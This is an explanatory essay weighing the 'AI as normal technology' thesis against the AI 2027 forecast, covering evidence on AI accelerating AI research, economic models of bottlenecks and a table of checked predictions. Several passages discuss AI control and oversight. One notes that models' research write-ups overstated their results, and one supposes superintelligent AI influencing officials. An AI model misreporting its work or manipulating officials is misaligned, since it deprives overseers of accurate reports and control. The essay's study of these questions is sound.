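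The group also argues that uncertainty does not justify ignoring a danger. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" trusted that most of the world changes slowly most of the time. The base-raters' rule is usually right, but in this case following it would have led governments to prepare too late.

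Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to speculative risks by funding research that would reduce the uncertainty. That was also the sensible response to the asteroid, but astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and nobody knows how much time AI researchers have.

The AI Futures Project would prepare even for dangers that are decades away, although it accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and that early preparation is more likely to be wasted. A precaution with a one in ten chance of proving useful is still worth taking if it would then prevent damage worth more than ten times its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations for AI, partly because a precaution against superintelligence, such as restricting who can build powerful models, may do harm in the meantime. That objection doesn't apply to the first three groups of resilience measures,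 and the AI Futures Project supports many of them.

### What both sides agreed in November 2025

In their joint statement in Asterisk, the two teams agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. They therefore agreed that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.

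Both teams also want developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to evaluate the models during and at the end of training. They want legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They think governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what the companies are doing, and should watch for rapid advances made in secret, which they consider potentially catastrophic.

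The two teams interpret the ban on AI control of critical systems differently. The *AI 2027* team thinks it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once developers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be dystopian, even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

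## Whether AI that improves AI would remove the bottlenecks

Unreliable products, old office routines and liability law all slow AI's spread beyond the laboratory. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive events to happen inside the laboratory, through recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. It thinks the resulting systems could overcome these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves RSI.

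### Why three adopters might be enough

The argument behind *AI 2027* begins with laboratories using their own models. The AI Futures Project points out that few regulations apply to these laboratories, that their staff are very good at using AI, and that they can put a new model to work at once. In this argument, each model speeds up the research that produces a better one. Once a laboratory has superintelligence, it can use the technology against obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

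The argument also depends on adoption by governments and armed forces. Officials who take advice from AI let it influence the rules on AI, which the group sees as another possible feedback loop. Governments whose armed forces depend on AI have a reason to keep the laboratories running. None of this requires hospitals or law firms to reorganise. The group accepts that industry has higher barriers, since someone has to build robots and refit factories, but it thinks AI could help with the planning and bureaucracy.

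Each step has less evidence than the one before. Laboratories clearly adopt their own models quickly, and there is now some evidence that this speeds up their research. Whether the gains compound is disputed. The last step depends on AI becoming far better than people at persuasion and planning, and measurements of research speed cannot show whether that will happen.

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation's role in AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment at which AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project replies that its own model contains no sudden jump either, and that a smooth exponential curve can still be dangerously steep.

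### Limits outside the model

Some of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would slow AI laboratories themselves. One is the need for slow experiments on people and organisations, such as drug trials. AI researchers may also concentrate on popular ideas. The essay cites an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas gained recognition less easily in fields that published more papers.

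Limits within the institutions that adopt AI would remain no matter how fast laboratories worked. Evidence of faster research therefore weakens the claim that laboratories will run short of ideas or data, but it is little help in predicting how long a court or hospital will take to change.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI does, and many readers took them as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan responded with a chain of six things that people tend to equate. He doesn't define all six, but the table gives a natural reading of each.

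| Link in the chain | Meaning | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task delegation | A researcher gives AI a task and checks the result | Common at AI companies |
| Task automation | AI does the whole task without a person | Zero per cent at Anthropic's highest level of automation |
| Process automation | AI also does the work that connects the tasks | None |
| Faster progress | The models improve sooner than they otherwise would | Probably happening at Anthropic |
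| Recursive self-improvement | AI builds its successor, which does the same | None; OpenAI says it isn't happening |
| Intelligence explosion | The loop accelerates to superintelligence | None |

Narayanan has two main reasons for expecting bottlenecks to remain even if AI improves AI. One is that people would still do the "interstitial tasks" between the automated ones, which would limit the pace. The other is a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers produce more while science as a whole advances more slowly by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas.

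He considers the human bottleneck desirable because it gives people enough opportunities to oversee the process. "Full RSI" could remove it, so he thinks closed-loop AI development is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. But he also argues that RSI would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, since "the bottlenecks are external", and told machine-learning researchers in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is hard to reconcile with the concession that RSI might damage the thesis. If all the important limits lie outside the laboratory, RSI should do the thesis little damage, so the concession suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are not certain those limits would hold.

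### Faster research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. The most quoted figure is the 26 percent reported in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It measures who does the work and does not show whether the work goes faster.

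METR estimated that Anthropic's models had risen on the company's capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing some fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

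This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, and it suggests that progress can accelerate before AI fully automates even single tasks. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests had clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the 80 per cent figure properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

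A change in training methods could also explain the timing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A blogger's comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that this acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company thus sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have adopted the same kind of training later. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. Its estimate of AI's role concerns the more recent acceleration, for which there is less public evidence.

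### Will the gains compound?

A one-off doubling of research speed would bring future models forward without causing an explosion. For an explosion, each improvement has to speed up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. If the first improvement takes *T* months, each improvement makes research *g* times faster, and each new one needs *d* times as much work as the last, the improvement after *n* rounds takes

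*T* × (*d*/*g*)ⁿ

Suppose the first improvement in AI takes 12 months and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and an endless series would fit into 48 months, though in practice something would run out first, such as chips. If each one needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Progress then slows down even though research speed still doubles each time.

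METR's result is much more informative about *g* than about *d*. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises findings by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. Progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. The article also summarises the futurist Ramez Naam's case from September, including his claim that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's report has since made that claim out of date, but not his argument about diminishing returns.

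Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't automatically provide more of it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic thought doubling progress would require staff to be about 40 times as productive, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour (a simplification), these estimates imply very different rates of future progress.

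| Source of estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Progress if labour becomes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 7.3 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands its model | 8 times | 4.6 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 2.4 times |

If METR is right that progress has about doubled, mainly because of AI, then Anthropic's figure is probably too high, since nobody claims that Anthropic's staff now work anywhere near 40 times as fast.

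Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. A doubling without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views of the bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later. Some new methods may also work only in very large models, where testing them takes a lot of computing power.

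Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, is more alarmed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in its own safety policy. Crossing it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors only that it might cross this threshold imminently.

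### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of progress. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss is low if it gives a high probability to whatever actually comes next. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token.

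Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on internal code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent, a year at the old rate would raise this to about 51 per cent, and a year at the new rate to about 58 per cent. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

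The figures are strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved rapidly, but not of the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that ordinary human research and unused computing power could account for much of the sudden fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it produced around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks an AI-assisted burst of advances in training could come as soon as 2027, so even he puts the main effect in the future.

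Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss. On a capability index, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the later model was far more capable. The old rate therefore understates how fast AI was improving before 2026, and the sevenfold change exaggerates the acceleration in what models can do. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited.

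Anthropic followed with its own loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomes loss as a shared measure but warns that it would need to be used with others. He also writes that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The companies best placed to fully automate AI improvement thus say they don't want to do so yet. Human choice could therefore delay it, though competition will put that choice under pressure.

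### Can AI have the ideas?

A closed loop would need AI to find new methods as well as run experiments. Models already do very well when the goal can be scored. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. In May 2025 its model made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 its model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

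In a more open-ended project, Anthropic's agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also worked for a combined 800 hours, several times as long as the human researchers, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

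*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a harder test set by Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated their results, which is a serious flaw when one system builds on another's findings. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

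This result is evidence against the claim that AI can already replace researchers, but it is weaker evidence about how much AI can speed them up. The test covered only one invention, and Epoch chose one that had succeeded, so most human researchers might also have failed to match it with the same time and budget.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate. Narayanan, whose team carried out the study, doesn't base his argument on it, and he thinks developers might soon overcome such weaknesses in creativity and judgement.

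Anthropic argues that the missing creativity may matter less than it seems, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, compares AI research to mathematics, where models could not add reliably in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He expects the persistence and wide knowledge that worked in mathematics to work on AI itself, because researchers can check many of the results.

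Lambert disagrees in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He writes that methods that improve a single score often fail to make a model more useful, and that the best researchers have to improve many things at once. He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher may benefit from running three or four, but few people could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day, and similar agents tend to try similar solutions. The mathematical results make it harder to dismiss AI as uncreative, but a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a change to a model can help programmers while worsening its advice to patients.

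### Fast laboratories in a slow economy

AI laboratories could move very quickly while most of the economy doesn't. Anthropic thinks AI will probably come to do much of the work of AI development while people still choose directions and judge results. The company writes that even with full recursive self-improvement, more intelligence could not reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election. It accepts that such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change for most people, but it also imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more, which is far beyond anything in the slow-diffusion scenario.

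Suppose AI laboratories made ten years of progress, at the earlier pace, during 2027 and 2028. A hospital in 2029 would have access to the models it might otherwise have had in 2037, but not to eight more years of trials, insurance claims or staff training. Better models would, however, give it more reason to change. A hospital may not rewrite its procedures to cut its costs by 5 per cent, but it might to cut them by 50 per cent, and politicians would find it harder to defend rules that prevented such savings. Fast progress could therefore speed up diffusion even if no AI system manipulated officials.

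Harm might spread faster than benefits. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and the bottleneck shifted from finding flaws to fixing them. A company has to test and install each repair, while an attacker can exploit a single unrepaired flaw without anyone's approval. If so, resilience measures designed for decades of gradual change would have to work within months.

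This middle case depends on the research loop staying lossy, or on people continuing to control it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, so repeating its assessment in late 2027 could help test this. If the pace were still about twice the old rate despite much stronger models, automation would be yielding diminishing returns. If it had risen to four or five times the old rate without a matching rise in computing power, the loop would be compounding.

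## Where slow diffusion ends

Suppose AI research never enters a runaway loop, and AI spreads through the economy over the next fifty years at the pace of earlier technologies. This could end in two very different ways. AI and robots might eventually do all the work, in which case slow diffusion only postpones the transformation that *AI 2027* forecasts. Or humans might always do some essential work, which would limit how far AI can change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's writings contain support for both.

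### What the proponents say about the long run

Narayanan and Kapoor say in Asterisk that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks and that strong AGI could arrive gradually. This sounds like a later version of the outcome in *AI 2027*, except that they also expect people to keep plenty of work directing and controlling AI.

"AI as Normal Technology", the original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an economic reason why work might not run out. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to things that machines can't yet do, including jobs that don't exist today. AI might therefore automate every task people do now without making human labour unnecessary. If AGI means a system that can do all economically valuable work, AGI keeps moving further away, because automation changes which work is valuable.

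The blogger theahura answers with a proof by induction, which assumes that AI does everything better than people and that whoever does a job better ends up doing it. If AI creates new jobs, AI will take those too, along with any jobs that follow. Only the demand for things made by people would survive, and theahura thinks that market is tiny, like the trade in hand-carved souvenirs. The proof is valid, but its premise that AI can do everything is the point in dispute. Past automation doesn't settle the dispute either, because each earlier machine did only a few things and so left people other work to move on to.

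Narayanan and Kapoor don't choose between the endpoints. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that they may eventually have to revise parts of their framework, but think that time is too far off to plan for. Their 50-year forecast about jobs extends only to about 2075. The figure of 50 to 100 years before a more radical change is the AI Futures Project's guess at their position.

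### Is there a ceiling on ability?

AI's effects might stay limited if it could never become vastly more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor write that intelligence is not well defined, especially not as a single scale running from animals through people to machines. They prefer to compare power, which people have always increased with tools. By that standard, modern people are already superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors, although both have much the same brains.

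The AI Futures Project responds by citing a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a person, because size, like intelligence, is not well defined. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good reply. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising, so defining intelligence does little to resolve the disagreement.

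The claim in "AI as Normal Technology" about particular tasks is easier to test. The paper argues that AI can far surpass people in only a few real-world cognitive tasks, because in many others the outcome depends partly on chance and people already do about as well as anyone could. One of its two examples is forecasting events such as elections.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, illustrates this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a probability *q* given everything anyone could know today, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of

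(*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)

A better forecaster can reduce (*p* − *q*)² to zero, but the irreducible error, *q* × (1 − *q*), remains. If a party has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election, someone who says 60 per cent can expect a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21. If human teams are already that close to perfect, no machine can beat them by much.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* likewise argues that some tasks, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain, have limits that even unlimited intelligence could not overcome. The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the human level. It suggests that someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were at the limit of forecasting, while someone writing in 2010 would have chosen "superforecasters", the small group of people whom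 the psychologist Philip Tetlock found unusually accurate. It concedes that the limit could be exactly where forecasters are now.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant the limit on forecasting accuracy to be a fixed number. Better polls make better forecasts possible, and *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) makes the same argument about data and methods in general. Suppose new polling could separate elections that all looked like 70 per cent chances into equal numbers of 90 per cent and 50 per cent chances. The perfect forecaster's expected score would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor add that human ability includes the use of tools such as AI, so progress in AI can improve human forecasts as well as AI ones. Their hypothesis is that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple software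 can reach nearly the best possible accuracy.

That version could be proved wrong, which is a strength. But the point about tools is less reassuring than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. If forecasting went the same way, people using AI would match AI only by repeating its answers.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 per cent. Using loose analogies with earlier advances, such as chess programs' lead over human champions, he estimates that when an event happens that a good prediction market had rated at 50 per cent, the best possible AI would on average have rated it at between 54 and 62 per cent. Such an AI would be far from omniscient, but a trader with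 that edge over thousands of bets would become very rich.

The other example is persuading people to act against their own interests. Irreducible error fits this example less well, because a person's refusal to hand over their savings isn't a matter of chance, and a skilled swindler can sometimes overcome it.

Even if the ceiling is real, it wouldn't stop AI from replacing human workers. A firm that could buy forecasts as good as its best team's for a hundredth of the cost would presumably do so. The AI Futures Project points out that AI no more capable than the brightest people would still run many times faster and be easy to copy. The ceiling argument therefore bears mainly on whether people could keep control of AI, and a different argument is needed to show that its economic effects would stay limited.

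### Tasks that cannot replace one another

Such a limit could come from tasks that are all necessary. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs someone to turn patients over in bed. Economists often represent this with a formula in which a shortage of one task holds back the total. A simple version makes output the harmonic mean of all the tasks:

*Y* = 1 / (*w*₁/*x*₁ + *w*₂/*x*₂ + …)

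Here *w* is a group's share of all tasks, and *x* is how much of each task in that group gets done, with today's amount set at 1. Output therefore also starts at 1.

Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of tasks free and unlimited. Their term in the formula falls to zero, and output rises to 1/0.2, or 5 times today's level. This figure assumes that the people who did those tasks now do nothing. If they all move to the remaining 20 per cent of tasks, each of these gets five times as much labour, and output rises to 1/(0.2/5), or 25 times today's level. The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that people who change jobs, such as accountants who become nurses, are as good at the work as those already doing it.

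The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, twice the figure that Demirer and colleagues used for software production. The table shows the highest output the economy could reach, as a multiple of today's, at that elasticity and at a lower one. Shortages do more damage when the elasticity is lower.

| Share of tasks that AI makes free | 0.5, labour stays put | 0.5, labour moves | 0.3, labour stays put | 0.3, labour moves |
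|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 2 | 10 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The limit depends heavily on the last few tasks. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 95 to 99 per cent lifts the limit more than raising it from zero to 80 per cent, and the limit disappears once AI can do everything. A bounded rise can still be large. A 5-fold rise over 50 years would add about 3.3 percentage points to annual growth, and a 25-fold rise about 6.6. Over a century, the same rises would add about 1.6 and 3.3 points.

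The lower elasticity comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists who call the essential tasks "weak links". They calculate that if AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. The gain is this small because they hold everything else constant, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let labour move and use an elasticity of 0.5. Output then rises 100-fold when AI does 90 per cent of tasks. They doubt that the elasticity is low enough to prevent very large gains, since the estimates they cite for substitution between capital and labour run from 0.45 to 0.87. These estimates don't measure quite the same thing as Jones and Tonetti's figure, which describes how well one task replaces another, because firms can also replace workers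 with machines within a task.

The same arithmetic produces an extreme form of Baumol's cost disease, which Jones (2025) thinks may limit AI's effect on growth. If AI increased the output of the automated 80 per cent of tasks a thousandfold and the output of the rest did not change, more than 99 per cent of spending would go on the 20 per cent that people still did, and people would earn nearly all the income.

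### Seventy-five years without an answer

Jones and Tonetti also use American history since 1950 to simulate how automation might unfold. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later productivity growth. In their account, growth comes mostly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. The weakest part of their evidence is the list of which tasks firms automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation was half as high as the list implies, the estimated gap between machines' and people's annual productivity growth falls from at least 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

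They consider three possible endings. If AI and robots eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If a few per cent of tasks stay human permanently, growth per person eventually falls to around 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. That is well below today's rate, so the economy could stagnate at a high level of income. Their examples of work that may stay human for at least several decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In the intermediate case, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and growth may or may not explode. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

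If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, these three futures look the same for the next 75 years. In the main case, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. These figures fit the slow-diffusion future well, but decades of gradual growth would not show which of the three futures lay ahead.

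If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth instead passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Modelled income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, though a real economy would run short of energy or materials first. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than even this faster scenario assumes, raising growth to at least 30 per cent by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

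Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but an attacker needs to break only one. AI that was superhuman only at programming could still help someone hack the financial system.

### Human work that growth no longer needs

People could also keep some work without limiting economic growth. In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work and asks what happens as computing power expands. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because computing power has more valuable uses. Fortune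 (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason.

This undermines theahura's proof, which assumes that the better worker always gets the job. That assumption may fail, because AI could be better than people at every job and still leave some jobs to them. But in Restrepo's model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If that computing power could earn $8 an hour elsewhere, an employer has no reason to pay a person more. Labour's share of national income then falls towards zero, so people may still have jobs but matter little to the economy.

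Much therefore depends on whether directing and checking AI is bottleneck work that only people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be, partly because they think society should insist on it. A law that required human approval for important decisions would deliberately create a weak link, but it might not limit growth much. If such rules reserved 1 per cent of tasks for people, output could still rise 100-fold under the harmonic mean, even if nobody changed jobs. The economic change would stay modest only if people kept a large share of the work.

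### Slow routes to full automation

Some economists take full automation seriously without expecting it soon. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds to explosive growth, meaning more than 30 per cent a year, by 2100, which leaves room for decades of slow change first. Someone who shares that view could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the next few decades and still expect *AI 2027* to be right about where AI leads.

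One reason for delay is that physical equipment takes time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. Even if someone had invented human-level AI that year, companies would have needed years to build enough chips, and robots for the physical jobs. They calculated that if the hardware for one AI worker cost about $15,000, explosive growth would require investing about 20 per cent of an economy's output, which is not an unusual share. But the hardware cost depends on how much computation a human brain performs, and estimates of that vary widely. At ten times the cost, explosive growth looked unlikely until hardware became cheaper.

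Laws could delay full automation for longer, but Erdil and Besiroglu think laws are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took the machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and the government eventually gave up. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to fail in a similar way, because a country that allowed full automation could become far richer and militarily stronger than its rivals.

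The English bans are an imperfect comparison, since they tried to keep foreigners from getting machines and didn't restrict their use at home. Governments have been much better at controlling who practises medicine or runs a nuclear power station in their own country. But no country has yet had to maintain such rules while a neighbour without them grew by 30 per cent a year.

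## Which predictions have held so far

Both camps have made claims that can be checked against events now or soon, although nobody will know for decades whether some essential work must always stay with people. The last column of the table gives the confidence in each verdict, which is low where the claim was vague or the best test is old.

| Who | Claim | Made | Outcome by December 2026 | Confidence |
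|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | April 2025 | Undecided; people led narrowly in October 2025 | Low |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will not clearly beat trained people at persuading others against their own interests | April 2025 | In doubt; a model has beaten untrained people | Low |
| Narayanan | A general-purpose assistant that works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his assessment | 2025 | Apparently none so far | Medium |
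| Both camps | One AI system may match experts on all the main benchmarks of 2025 by 2027 or 2028 | November 2025 | Ahead of schedule | Medium |
| Both camps | AI will probably be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 | November 2025 | Failed in mathematics, open in experimental science | High for mathematics |
| *AI 2027* | The best score on SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | April 2025 | Missed, at 74.5% | High |
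| *AI 2027* | The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in late 2025 and $55 billion in 2026 | April 2025 | Beaten in 2025, roughly on course in 2026 | High for 2025, medium for 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | AI increasingly speeds up AI research during 2025 and 2026 | April 2025 | Far behind in February 2026, apparently ahead by November | Low |
| *AI 2027* | China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026 | April 2025 | Missed | Medium |

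### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor stand by both predictions, which compare AI with trained people, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and models the same questions about future events and scores their answers once the outcomes are known. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. A tie would not contradict the prediction, which rules out only a clear lead for AI. ForecastBench also includes many questions outside geopolitics, on subjects such as share prices and economic data.

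The persuasion claim looks weaker. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer them by chat towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either a person, paid extra for success, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The model was more persuasive in both directions, and the people it steered towards wrong answers earned less as a result. They therefore acted against their own interests, though only for small sums and on questions where many must have been unsure anyway. The human persuaders were also not trained in persuasion. A contest against experienced fundraisers or salespeople, with more at stake, would be a much closer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

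### An assistant that works out of the box

In a 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan accepted that a general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his assessment of how fast AI will affect the world. *AI 2027* did not predict one for 2025 either. Its scenario for mid-2025 has companies advertising agents that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) counts this as correct. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and few people adopted it.

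A year later the models were far better, but GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OpenAI's test of how well models operate a computer. Users who still have to check whether a flight was really booked do not yet have the assistant Narayanan described. This conclusion is less firm because he and Cotra did not agree on a success rate in advance, and because programmers could reasonably say they already have such an assistant for code.

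In Asterisk, the two teams jointly forecast that AI might beat benchmarks while still failing at everyday errands. They have been right so far, and the same model's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 fits the forecast.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

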